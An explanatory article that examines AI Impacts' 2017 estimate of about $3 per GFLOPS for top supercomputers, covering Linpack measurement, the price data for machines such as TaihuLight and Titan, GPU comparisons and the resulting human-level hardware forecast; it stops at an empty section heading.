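# The price of computing in top supercomputers: AI Impacts' 2017 estimate and what followed

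## Measuring the price of computing, and what was known before 2017

The price of computing is the amount a buyer pays for a machine that calculates at a given speed. It has fallen for most of a century, by so much that researchers measure the decline in factors of ten. Supercomputers, which governments and companies buy for climate prediction, weapons research and oil exploration, are a small and poorly documented part of that history. AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017) estimated the price of top supercomputers at around $3 for every billion calculations per second.

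AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, is a small research project on when AI might match human ability and what would follow. It writes for AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers whose decisions depend on the answer. It took up the price of hardware early. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) started from two extreme cases. In one, the brain runs on simple methods, and AI of human ability will arrive about as soon as a big project can afford as much computing as a brain does. In the other, the brain depends on undiscovered algorithms, and cheap hardware will not help much. Grace thought the truth probably lay somewhere between, which would make the moment when that much computing becomes affordable "a disproportionately likely time" for such AI to appear.

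To predict when that moment will come, a forecaster needs to know how much computing a brain does, what computing costs today, how fast the cost is falling, and how much somebody would pay. The predicted date depends heavily on how fast the cost falls. One of the brain estimates Grace used, a billion billion operations per second, implied a cost of about $100,000 an hour in 2015. To compete with a person who costs $100 an hour, that hardware had to become a thousand times cheaper. If each factor of ten takes four years, as Grace assumed, the date is 2027. If each takes 7.7 years, another estimate at the time, the date is 2038. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, which reported a slower trend for 2011 to 2017, said more generally that prices leaving their long-run path is one of the main ways such forecasts can go wrong.

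### Speed, precision and the TOP500

The usual unit of computing speed is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. One GFLOPS (gigaFLOPS) is a billion of these per second, and one petaFLOPS is a million GFLOPS. Price-performance is speed per dollar of purchase price, or its inverse, dollars per GFLOPS. It excludes the cost of electricity, cooling and staff. A machine that costs $100 million and runs at 10 petaFLOPS costs $10 per GFLOPS.

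A computer can hold each number in 64 bits (double precision), 32 bits (single precision) or 16 bits (half precision). Using fewer bits makes each operation cheaper, so a price per GFLOPS in half precision is not directly comparable with one in double precision.

The standard record for supercomputers is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines that has come out every June and November since 1993. Its compilers rank machines by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark in which the machine solves a large, dense system of linear equations. The standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations for a system of n equations. The operator picks an n that suits the machine, usually one that makes the system nearly fill the memory, then times the run and divides the number of operations by the time in seconds. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires full 64-bit arithmetic throughout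 and rules out shortcuts such as solving the system in lower precision and then refining the answer.

The best speed a machine reaches this way is its Rmax. Its Rpeak is a theoretical maximum, which TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a "paper computation". It is the number of operations per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second, summed over all the chips. For instance, an Intel Itanium 2 processor at 1.5 GHz could finish four operations per cycle, so its peak was 6 GFLOPS.

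The gap between the two numbers can be large. Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020), in *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, give the example of Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with an Rpeak of about 201 petaFLOPS and an Rmax of 143.5, or 71% of the peak. Anyone who divides Summit's price by Rmax will therefore get a figure 40% higher than someone who divides by Rpeak. Older machines could fall much further short. According to MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark*, the Cray-1 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research was the fastest machine on an early version of the test in 1977, at 14 million operations per second. Its peak was 160 million. (That test used only 100 equations, which did not give a fast machine much room to show its speed.)

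Even Rmax measures speed on only one, very regular kind of work, and the TOP500's compilers warn that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance. The table, as TOP500 describes it, gives the manufacturer, site, year, number of processors and both speeds, but not the price, which is the figure that matters most here.

### Doubling times, tenfold times and yearly growth

Authors in this field report the same kind of trend in several ways, and it is easy to compare the wrong numbers. Suppose computing per dollar grows by a fraction g each year. After t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. The tenfold time T is the number of years that makes this equal to ten:

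(1 + g)^T = 10, so T = 1 / log₁₀(1 + g)

The doubling time D solves the same equation with 2 in place of 10. Since log₁₀ 2 is 0.301, D is 0.301 times the tenfold time T, and T is 3.32 times D. With growth of 77% a year, log₁₀ 1.77 is 0.248, so T is 1 / 0.248, or 4.03 years.

| Tenfold time | Doubling time | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 years | 78% | 44% |
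| 5 years | 1.5 years | 58% | 37% |
| 7.7 years | 2.3 years | 35% | 26% |
| 10 years | 3.0 years | 26% | 21% |
| 16 years | 4.8 years | 15% | 13% |

Economists often use logarithmic growth rates, which are lower than ordinary ones when growth is fast. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus reports that computing per dollar grew between 1992 and 2002 by 62% a year on the logarithmic measure, or 86% on the ordinary one. A reader who mistook the 62% for an ordinary rate would calculate that computing per dollar took 4.8 years to grow tenfold, instead of the correct 3.7.

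### AI Impacts' review of the long-run trend

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (March 2015) collected four earlier attempts to measure the trend, all adjusted for inflation but in different units. Two used MIPS (millions of instructions per second), an old measure with a poor reputation because one instruction may do far more work than another. In a later draft of *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) compared using MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute.

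Nordhaus's own study was the first of the four. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, collected 107 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2001, and needed one yardstick for all of them. For machines too old for modern benchmarks he borrowed a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

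The numerator is the amount of information one operation delivers, and the denominator is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. Nordhaus spread each machine's price over its working life and added running costs, so his figures reflect the price of using a computer more than the price of buying one. AI Impacts gives his unit as millions of standard operations per second (MSOPS), roughly equal to MIPS.

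The second source was a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on what it would take to emulate a human brain in a computer. They used a separate collection of processor prices by John McCallum and measured both MIPS and FLOPS, using Linpack results for FLOPS. The third, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014), extended an existing series of MIPS per dollar with figures from hardware review sites. The fourth was a table on Wikipedia of the cheapest hardware that could reach one GFLOPS in various years.

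| Source | Unit | Tenfold time, long run | Tenfold time, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | MSOPS | about 5 years (since 1940) | 4 years (1980s and 1990s) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | 7.7 years | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | about 5 years (since 1940) | 4 years (2000 to 2014) |
| Wikipedia | FLOPS | 3.9 years (over 54 years) | about 3 years (since 1997) |

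AI Impacts concluded that computing per dollar had probably risen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, whether measured in FLOPS or MIPS. Since the 1940s, a tenfold rise had taken about five years for MIPS and 7.7 years for FLOPS.

Nordhaus and the Muehlhauser and Rieber series both draw heavily on Moravec's data, so the agreement on MIPS is weaker evidence than it seems. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures do not appear to draw heavily on that data and are close to the others, which is some reassurance.

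The two long-run estimates in FLOPS are that the price falls tenfold every 3.9 years or every 7.7 years. Over 54 years, the first implies about fourteen tenfold falls and the second seven, so they differ by a factor of about ten million. AI Impacts sensibly chose 7.7 years, with an uncertainty range of 6.5 to 9.2, because Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds of entries from before 1990 and Wikipedia had two. For recent decades, however, the Wikipedia table was the only one of the four with an estimate in FLOPS, and AI Impacts called that table "dubious". Its researchers spent about half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 entry and failed; the price was more than ten times lower than any they could find. The four-year figure therefore had decent support in MIPS but rather little in FLOPS, the unit people use for supercomputers.

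Some signs also suggested that the trend might not last. AI Impacts noticed what looked like a sharp decline in the last few years of the Muehlhauser and Rieber data. Muehlhauser and Rieber still saw an exponential trend in computations per dollar, but they questioned how long it could continue. Improvement in memory chips had already slowed, and hard drive prices had hardly moved since floods in Thailand wrecked several factories in 2011.

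None of this was about supercomputers in particular. AI Impacts ended its review with a list of further work, which included treating desktop processors, supercomputers and GPUs (graphics processors, which by then also did general calculation) separately. The choice of hardware could matter a lot for forecasts. Grace noted that Sandberg and Bostrom projected that $1 million would buy enough hardware for their simplest brain model in 2042 if they extrapolated from ordinary computers, but in 2019 if they extrapolated from supercomputers.

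### Supercomputers on their own

Scattered prices for supercomputers were available. Nordhaus, for example, reported that IBM's Blue Horizon had a speed of 1,700 GFLOPS and a list price of $50 million in 2002, or about $30,000 per GFLOPS. He estimated that this was 34 times the price per GFLOPS of a Dell personal computer. But the Dell dated from 2004, and at the rate of decline in his data, prices would fall by a factor of more than three in two years, so the ratio between machines of the same year was probably closer to ten.

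A month after AI Impacts' review, The Next Platform (2015), a trade publication on high-performance computing, tried to compile a full series of supercomputer prices and speeds. Its editors searched their archives for figures on well-known machines and converted the prices to 2015 dollars. The table in *Show Me The Money* runs from the Cray 1A of 1977 to Aurora, a 180-petaFLOPS machine that Intel and Cray were due to deliver to Argonne National Laboratory in 2018. Between those two machines, peak speed rose by a factor of 1.125 billion and speed per dollar by a factor of 225 million.

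The Next Platform did not give this as a rate. A factor of 225 million is 8.35 factors of ten, so over 41 years it works out to a tenfold increase about every 4.9 years, or growth of 60% a year. That is a little slower than AI Impacts' four years for computing in general and much faster than its 7.7 years for FLOPS since the 1940s, though the estimates cover different periods.

By the editors' figures, nearly all of the gain in speed came from cheaper computing, and the rest came from bigger budgets. If speed rose 1.125 billion times and speed per dollar 225 million times, the price of the machine rose five times in real terms. Over 41 years, that is growth of 66% a year in speed and 60% a year in speed per dollar. The editors concluded that it is much easier to build a faster supercomputer than to make calculation cheaper, but their figures support a smaller difference.

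The last machine in the series, Aurora, had been planned but not built, and its announcement allowed for an expansion to 450 petaFLOPS without making clear whether the contract price included it. The other prices are also uncertain, as The Next Platform acknowledged. A supercomputer contract usually covers services, software and storage as well as processors, and some of the contracts were for upgrades to existing systems. One $290 million contract covered two machines, ASCI Purple and BlueGene/L, and the editors used their judgment to divide the price between the machines. Two entries were list prices for full-sized systems that, as far as the editors knew, no customer had ever bought. A reader pointed out in the comments that the price of Tianhe-1A, a Chinese machine, was off by a factor of 1,000, and the editors corrected it to about $20 million per petaFLOPS, or $20 per GFLOPS.

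Better figures are hard to get because few people who have them want to publish them. One commenter said that vendors treat prices as proprietary, and that laboratories sign contracts years before delivery, so nobody thinks to ask about the price by the time a machine is running. Another said that US agencies can sometimes withhold procurement data requested under freedom-of-information laws.

Over four decades, errors of this kind have little effect on the estimated tenfold time. If the price of Aurora were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the estimate would still fall between 4.7 and 5.1 years. Shorter series are much more sensitive to such errors. Over ten years, with a true tenfold time of five years, the same error in a single end point would give an estimate anywhere from 4.3 to 5.9 years.

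## The 2017 estimate for top supercomputers

AI Impacts published its estimate for top supercomputers on 8 November 2017, on a page of about 200 words. The estimate comes from a much shorter series than The Next Platform's. The researchers took the measured speeds (Rmax) of the ten fastest machines from the TOP500 and searched for their prices in what they called "a variety of less credible sources". They found nine prices and divided each by the machine's speed to get dollars per GFLOPS.

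The cheapest of the nine was Sunway TaihuLight, a machine in Wuxi, China, that had led the TOP500 since June 2016. The headline figure of around $3 per GFLOPS comes from its price of $2.94. That was about a hundred times the price of peak performance on some GPUs.

Prices seemed to be falling, but not consistently, and AI Impacts considered the slope ambiguous because there were so few machines. The K computer, a Japanese machine from 2011, cost far more per GFLOPS than later machines, and seems to have cost far more than earlier ones too. The Next Platform put Tianhe-1A, from 2010, at $20 per GFLOPS, while the K computer cost $89 per GFLOPS by peak speed a year later. The drop after the K computer is therefore weak evidence about the trend.

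AI Impacts therefore looked at the best price on offer, which had roughly halved in the last four to five years. A tenfold fall takes 3.32 halvings, which would take 3.32 × 4 = 13.3 years at four years per halving, or 3.32 × 5 = 16.6 years at five. These round to the published range of 13 to 17 years. The range reflects only the uncertainty about whether the halving took four years or five, not any error in the prices themselves. It also depends on the rate seen over one halving continuing for more than two others.

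### Prices for six machines

AI Impacts named only TaihuLight and the K computer in its text, but it had already collected prices for several other top machines. *The cost of TEPS*, its page about another measure of computer speed, gives four of these prices. Its *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018), most of which dates from 2015, gives Titan's. The table below is a reconstruction from those prices and the speeds in the November list of TOP500 (2017). TaihuLight's price is calculated from the figure of $2.94 per GFLOPS. The last column gives the tenfold time from comparing each machine with TaihuLight alone.

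| Machine | Date | Price | Rmax (petaFLOPS) | Dollars per GFLOPS | Tenfold time to TaihuLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | November 2011 | $1,000 million | 10.5 | $95 | 3.0 years |
| Sequoia | June 2012 | $250 million | 17.2 | $14.56 | 5.8 years |
| Mira | June 2012 | $50 million (projected) | 8.6 | $5.82 | 13.4 years |
| Titan | November 2012 | $97 million | 17.6 | $5.51 | 13.1 years |
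| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | $390 million | 33.9 | $11.52 | 5.1 years |
| TaihuLight | June 2016 | $273 million | 93.0 | $2.94 | |

Mira may not have been one of the nine. It was sixth in the TOP500 in June 2016 but had dropped to eleventh by November 2017, and AI Impacts did not give the date of the list it used.

The prices vary a lot in reliability. The price of Sequoia came from its buyer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which told a reporter what it had spent. The price of Tianhe-2 came from a website's list of the world's top ten supercomputers. AI Impacts assumed that the prices covered only hardware, although most of its sources did not specify this. It doubted that the prices were "particularly reliable".

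TaihuLight's price is easier to check. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN reported a cost of 1.8 billion yuan, or around $273 million, which matches AI Impacts' figure. DatacenterDynamics converted the same 1.8 billion yuan to $270 million. Jack Dongarra, one of the compilers of the TOP500, put it at about $280 million in *International HPC Activities*, a set of slides from September 2016. All three reports start from the same figure in yuan, so they confirm AI Impacts' arithmetic but are not independent measurements of the cost. Depending on the exchange rate, the result ranges only from $2.90 to $3.01 per GFLOPS.

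The speed is better documented. TOP500 lists an Rmax of 93.0 petaFLOPS and an Rpeak of 125.4, and dividing by the peak would lower the price to $2.18 per GFLOPS. But TaihuLight suits Linpack unusually well. According to Dongarra, each of its processors can do about 22 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, compared with about 7 for Intel's Xeon Phi chips. Linpack reuses each number many times, so slow memory has little effect on the result. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on moving data, TaihuLight reached 0.32 petaFLOPS. That works out to about $850 per GFLOPS, which is a better guide than the $3 Linpack figure for a buyer whose work resembled HPCG.

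The cheapest supercomputer per GFLOPS may not have been in the top ten. In 2015 AI Impacts found L-CSC, a smaller machine still under construction, and extrapolated that it would cost $2.39 per GFLOPS when finished. If it did, the best price for supercomputers of any size did not fall between 2015 and 2017. AI Impacts could find no later data on L-CSC to confirm this projection, but it is a reason to apply the $3 figure only to the largest machines.

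### How much the data can bear

In the table, the time for a tenfold fall in price ranges from 3 years to more than 13, depending on the starting machine. Only the times measured from Mira and Titan are close to AI Impacts' range. A comparison of best prices has to start from these two because they were the cheapest machines of 2012.

Best prices are reasonable to compare, since a forecaster wants to know how cheaply somebody could buy the computing. Comparing an ordinary machine with a later bargain would exaggerate the fall in price. The list of the ten fastest machines may add to the exaggeration, because an old machine stays on it only if it was exceptionally large when new, and its buyer may have paid heavily for that size. However, using the best price favors underreported costs, because a machine reported at half its true cost is likely to look like the best deal of its year.

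Mira's price may well be a mistake of this kind. The $50 million figure was a forecast from an unknown source, made before Mira existed, and Argonne National Laboratory paid for the machine out of a $180 million grant. AI Impacts noted that if Mira took most of the grant, it cost more per unit of performance than Sequoia. At the full $180 million, Mira would have cost $21 per GFLOPS, and the rate of decline from Mira to TaihuLight would imply a tenfold fall in price every 4.7 years instead of every 13.4.

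AI Impacts considered Sequoia's price the more reliable of the two. Starting from Sequoia gives 5.8 years, fairly close to the 4.9 years that The Next Platform's four-decade series implies. So the case for a slowdown in supercomputers depends heavily on Titan.

Even if Titan's price is right, an error in TaihuLight's matters a great deal. The Next Platform's *China Topples United States As Top Supercomputer User* (2016) gives November 2012 for Titan's first appearance on the list and June 2016 for TaihuLight's, which is an interval of 3.58 years. The price fell by a factor of 5.51 / 2.94, or about 1.88. The tenfold time is then

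T = 3.58 / log₁₀ 1.88 = 13.1 years

If TaihuLight cost 30% less, the price of computing fell by a factor of 2.68 and the tenfold time is 8.4 years. If it cost 30% more, the factor is 1.45 and the tenfold time is a little over 22 years. An error of up to 30% in this one price therefore gives a wider range of tenfold times than the one AI Impacts published.

AI Impacts was right to call the slope ambiguous, and fitting a line through all the machines does little to clarify it. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of the six prices gives a tenfold fall every 4.7 years. Excluding the K computer changes this to a tenfold fall every 8.6 years, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a tenfold fall every 3 years to a price rise of 26% a year.

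Less than three weeks after the page appeared, Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, described the search for hardware prices and speeds in general as "a real mess", in which resolving one error mostly led to several more. Grace wrote that noise could hide half an order of magnitude of progress (a factor of 3.2) over a few years. The price of computing fell by a factor of 1.9 from Titan to TaihuLight.

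### What the prices include

Inflation and electricity have only a minor effect on these prices. AI Impacts did not state any adjustment for inflation, but US consumer prices rose only about 5% between the two listings, and correcting for that shortens the time for a tenfold fall in price from 13 years to 12. AI Impacts estimated that three years of electricity would add 13% to Titan's hardware cost.

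The choice of exchange rate affects the dollar price of the K computer more than that of Tianhe-2, because the yen moved further than the yuan. AI Impacts' source for Tianhe-2 converted 2.4 billion yuan to $390 million, while CGTN, citing Chinese media, later converted 2.5 billion yuan to $367 million. Japan's Cabinet Office put the K computer project at 111.1 billion yen, of which 79.3 billion went on the system, 19.3 billion on the facility and 12.6 billion on applications. At 80 yen to the dollar, about the rate in 2011, the system alone cost $990 million, which is close to the $1 billion AI Impacts used. At 110 yen, nearer the rate in 2017, it cost $720 million.

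The K computer cost about $69 to $132 per GFLOPS, depending on the exchange rate and how much of the project is counted. Even the lowest figure is more than four times Sequoia's price, which makes the K computer an outlier. Development costs are one likely reason, since Japan's government funded the project partly to maintain the country's ability to develop supercomputers. A reader commenting on The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* listed the K computer among a few machines that were expensive because their builders tried to deliver them years ahead of the industry.

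TaihuLight's price has a similar problem. According to Dongarra, the 1.8 billion yuan covered the building, applications and software as well as the hardware. If hardware made up 71% of the total, the system's share of the K computer project, then TaihuLight's hardware cost about $195 million, or $2.10 per GFLOPS. At the rate of decline from Titan to TaihuLight, the price per GFLOPS would then take 8.5 years to fall tenfold. A 30% error is therefore realistic to test.

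Development costs could instead raise the total. DatacenterDynamics included research and development in the 1.8 billion yuan, but Dongarra's list does not mention it, and a separate national program supported work on the processor. If that program paid for the chip's design, the full cost of TaihuLight was higher than $273 million.

For Titan, the $97 million was the price of an upgrade. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2011) already owned Jaguar, a 2.3-petaFLOPS machine, and hired the manufacturer Cray to replace its processors, memory and network and to add GPUs. The laboratory had not settled the number of GPUs, but expected to add between 7,000 and 18,000 in the second phase, for a peak of 10 to 20 petaFLOPS. In a press release reprinted in HotHardware's *Cray to Upgrade Its XT5 “Jaguar” Supercomputer at ORNL* (2011), Cray valued the contract at "more than $97 million" for products and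 services, and said that further upgrade options would raise the total.

TOP500 lists Titan with a peak of 27.1 petaFLOPS and 560,640 cores. Each node has a 16-core processor and a GPU that counts as 14 cores, so Titan had 560,640 / 30 = 18,688 GPUs, slightly more than the top of the range the laboratory had planned. Oak Ridge may well have paid more than $97 million for it, and a buyer starting from scratch would almost certainly have paid more than that. The Next Platform wrote in 2016 that the largest machines tend to cost on the order of $200 million. At that price, Titan would have cost $11.37 per GFLOPS, and at the rate of decline from Titan to TaihuLight, the price per GFLOPS would fall tenfold in about six years.

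## Comparison with consumer processors, and use in forecasts

In late 2017 AI Impacts also collected prices for the processors in ordinary computers. GPUs seemed to be getting cheaper at about the same rate as top supercomputers, but the best GPU prices were about a hundred times lower. AI Impacts did not know why. Most of the gap comes from differences in how it measured the two kinds of hardware, and those differences also affected its forecast of when computers would match the human brain.

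### GPU and CPU prices in 2017

AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* lists the lowest prices its researchers found for each type of hardware in November 2017, and a February 2018 price for TPUs, Google's AI chips.

| Hardware | Dollars per GFLOPS | Type of speed figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, single precision | $0.03 to $0.30 | theoretical peak |
| GPUs, double precision | $0.30 to $0.80 | theoretical peak |
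| CPUs | $0.71 | measured on Geekbench |
| TPUs | $0.95 | unclear |
| Top supercomputers | $2.94 | measured on Linpack |
| Amazon cloud computing, three-year rental | $158 | measured on Geekbench |

The $0.03 figure for GPUs is the price of peak speed on the cheapest cards. AI Impacts believed that peak speeds were anywhere from somewhat too high to ten times too high, so it allowed for a real price of up to $0.30.

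The CPU price is much less reliable. It comes from a few popular models on Geekbench, a consumer benchmark whose versions gave results that differed by a factor of five, and AI Impacts used a version that gives high speeds and therefore low prices. The price could therefore be $3.55 per GFLOPS rather than $0.71, so CPUs may have been no cheaper than TaihuLight. In 2015 AI Impacts had found no CPU below $11 per GFLOPS, and a fifteenfold fall in under three years is hard to believe. AI Impacts gave no trend for CPUs. Its historical CPU data from Passmark, another benchmark, dropped suddenly at one point, which AI Impacts attributed to a change in the benchmark.

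AI Impacts had two usable series for GPUs. One combined launch prices with peak single-precision speeds, mostly from Wikipedia. In that series, speed per dollar rose by between 3.2 times in eight years and ten times in ten years, so a tenfold increase took 10 to 16 years. The other series came from old copies of Passmark's list of the most cost-effective GPUs. The best entries came and went in a way that looked like error, so AI Impacts followed the 95th percentile of the top 50 instead. That measure doubled every 3.7 years, which means it rose tenfold in 12 years.

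Both figures are close to the 13 to 17 years for supercomputers, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of hardware were improving together. The supercomputer figure is very uncertain, and it is for double precision. When AI Impacts plotted GPU prices in double precision, it found no progress in five years, and the most recent cards were markedly worse. It set that data aside because it guessed that manufacturers were trading double-precision speed for single-precision speed. That was reasonable for judging GPUs, since most of their work needs no more than single precision, but it means that the two similar rates are for different precisions. In double precision, the best supercomputer prices were falling while the best consumer GPU prices were not.

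### Why the gap was a hundredfold

AI Impacts compared TaihuLight's measured speed with the peak speed of GPUs. It noted that peak speed is usually about twice measured speed, which left a factor of about fifty to explain.

Most of the gap between TaihuLight's $2.94 and the $0.03 for GPUs comes from precision. TaihuLight's price is for double precision, because TOP500 requires 64-bit arithmetic, while the GPU price is for single precision. AI Impacts wrote that the lowest prices in the two precisions were similar, but its own table lists double-precision prices of $0.30 to $0.80. TaihuLight was about 4 to 10 times as expensive as that.

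A desktop computer from October 2017 shows how much precision matters. It is the last entry in AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015, later updated). The complete system, with three AMD RX Vega 64 graphics cards, cost about $2,050.

| Precision | Peak speed (teraFLOPS) | Dollars per GFLOPS | TaihuLight's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 75 | $0.027 | 108 |
| Single | 38 | $0.054 | 55 |
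| Double | 2.6 | $0.79 | 3.7 |

Wikipedia listed this machine at $0.03 per GFLOPS (a thousandth of a teraFLOPS), which is its price in half precision. According to the hardware database TechPowerUp, each card runs in double precision at a sixteenth of its single-precision speed. AI Impacts found other processors that were up to 32 times slower in double precision, and some that apparently could not do it at all.

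Supercomputers also run much faster when they use fewer bits per number. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) describes a variant of HPL that does the main calculation in lower precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan, a US Department of Energy machine, runs at 1.742 exaFLOPS (1.742 billion GFLOPS) on HPL and 16.7 exaFLOPS on the variant, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. Its price per GFLOPS is therefore almost ten times lower on the variant.

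In double precision, TaihuLight still cost 3.7 times as much per GFLOPS as the desktop machine. Part of that gap arises because TaihuLight's price is based on measured speed and the desktop machine's on peak speed. Feldman (2016) reported in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak on Linpack. Titan, which relied on GPUs, reached 65%. If the desktop machine also reached 65%, it would cost $1.21 per measured GFLOPS, and TaihuLight would be 2.4 times as expensive.

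The rest may come from what the prices include. For GPUs and CPUs, AI Impacts counted only the retail price of the card or chip. It had found in 2015 that a complete server cost 36% more than the four processors inside it. The three Vega cards cost $1,497 at launch ($499 each), and the complete desktop cost 37% more. But TaihuLight also needed a network to join its 40,960 processors, and its price covered more than hardware. Counting only its hardware, at a rough estimate of $2.10 per GFLOPS, lowers its price per GFLOPS to 1.7 times the desktop's.

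Many supercomputers use data-center GPUs, which are better at double precision than gaming cards but cost far more. The Next Platform's *Tesla GPU Accelerator Bang For The Buck, Kepler To Volta* reports that in June 2017 Dell charged $5,780 and $7,278 for two versions of Nvidia's P100. Each peaks at about 4,670 GFLOPS in double precision, so the cards cost $1.24 and $1.56 per GFLOPS. Nine months later Dell was charging 73% more, or $2.14 and $2.70 per GFLOPS. Prices varied widely between sellers, and cryptocurrency miners were pushing up demand. Still, a buyer could pay almost as much per GFLOPS for the cards alone as China had paid for all of TaihuLight. Compared in double precision, these prices show no sign of a large premium for top supercomputers.

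### The $3 ceiling

AI Impacts put the price of computing in 2017 at between $0.03 and $3 per GFLOPS. The upper limit came from its own earlier work. In 2015 it had found prices of $3.22 to $4.17 for six combinations of CPUs and GPUs, 10 to 100 times higher than its new GPU estimate. It did not believe that GPUs had improved so much in two years, and concluded that there must be an error somewhere. Until it found the error, it would allow for a price as high as $3, and it pointed out that supercomputers cost about the same. (It also converted the range into hourly costs over three years, but these are ten times too low: $3 spread over 26,280 hours is $0.00011 an hour, not $0.000011.)

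Precision probably explains much of this discrepancy too. The 2015 speeds came from Linpack and from DGEMM, a test of double-precision matrix multiplication. Nvidia's GTX 970, released in 2014 at $329, had a peak of 3,494 GFLOPS in single precision, or $0.09 per GFLOPS, and 109 GFLOPS in double precision, or $3.02 per GFLOPS, a difference of a factor of 32. In 2018, AI Impacts acknowledged that its measurements were not entirely comparable, but it did not expect this to cause such a large discrepancy.

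The bottom of the range is thus a peak price in single precision, and the top is a measured price in double precision, so the two are estimates of different quantities.

### When hardware would match the brain

The range went straight into a forecast. In AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), "human-level hardware" means hardware that does as many computations per second as a human brain at no greater cost. If a dollar buys C FLOPS today and this grows by a factor of R each year, then after T years it buys C × Rᵀ. Setting that equal to H, the FLOPS per dollar that would match a human, gives

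T = log(H/C) / log(R)

For H, AI Impacts took 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS as the speed of the brain. It assumed that a person earns very roughly $100 an hour and that hardware lasts three years, so a machine that runs continuously can cost $2.6 million and still compete. Dividing gives H = 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar. C was 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOPS per dollar, which is the range from $3 to $0.03 per GFLOPS turned upside down. R was 1.16 to 1.78, for tenfold times of 16 and 4 years. (Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated growth of 49% a year for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, which is inside this range.)

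The published result was −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means human-level hardware already exists. Both ends of the range use the slow growth rate, because slower growth puts the date further from the present, whether it is past or future. The table gives the results for the other combinations.

| Speed of the brain | Price per GFLOPS | Years at 16% growth | Years at 78% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
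| Low estimate | $0.03 | −14 | −3.5 |
| Low estimate | $3 | 17 | 4.5 |
| High estimate | $0.03 | 10 | 2.5 |
| High estimate | $3 | 41 | 10.5 |

The longest wait for human-level hardware falls from 41 years at the slow growth rate to 10.5 at the fast rate. The choice of price matters as much, since moving from $0.03 to $3 adds 31 years at the slow rate and 8 at the fast rate. At $3, human-level hardware is still in the future in every case.

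AI Impacts then repeated the calculation with probability distributions instead of end points. This gave −14 to 22 years with the brain estimates above and −31 to 99 years with a much wider set. It weighted the two versions 60 to 40 and estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. It was "not confident about these estimates".

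The 30% looks too high, at least for the narrower brain estimates, because H and C are in different units. AI Impacts originally estimated the brain's performance in TEPS (traversed edges per second), which measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a very large network, and so how well it moves data. *Brain performance in TEPS* gives a range of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. To convert this to FLOPS, AI Impacts compared top supercomputers' scores on both measures and found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOPS on the TOP500. Dividing the brain's TEPS by that ratio gives almost exactly the forecast's range of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

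The brain estimate is therefore in double-precision Linpack FLOPS, so the matching price is the supercomputer price. With that price, the formula gives 4.5 to 41 years. Even with double-precision GPUs at $0.30, the earliest date would be a few months in the future, whereas the published range starts 14 years in the past. The much wider set of brain estimates still leaves some chance that human-level hardware existed by 2017.

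### Are supercomputer prices relevant to AI?

In its 2017 price table, AI Impacts marked supercomputers as "Expensive, so less relevant" because GPUs seemed far cheaper.

Two years earlier, in *The cost of TEPS*, AI Impacts had argued that prices near the top of the range were "particularly relevant" because AI would need systems roughly as large as the brain. Even if a laptop provided TEPS at a lower price than a supercomputer, it would provide too few to run a brain efficiently. Moving data between parts of the machine would probably be a bottleneck at that scale. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* used TEPS prices from the supercomputer Sequoia to estimate that hardware with the brain's communication capacity would have cost $200 million to $7 billion in 2015.

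The same page also gives figures for an iPad 3, which cost $350 and reached 0.03 billion TEPS. Spread over five years, that came to $0.26 an hour per billion TEPS, the same as Sequoia. AI Impacts took this as a sign that the price per TEPS probably did not differ greatly between small and large machines. But the test ran on a single iPad, and the price does not include the network that ten thousand of them would need to work on one problem.

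AI developers have since built very large machines out of chips that are fast at low-precision arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and $7 billion of hardware. So AI did need machines on the scale of supercomputers, as argued in 2015, and it was right to look elsewhere for cheap chips, as in the 2017 table. Neither price in the 2017 range fits such a machine well, because the $3 price is for arithmetic more precise than most AI work needs and the $0.03 price leaves out the servers and the network.

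### Carey's limit on AI spending

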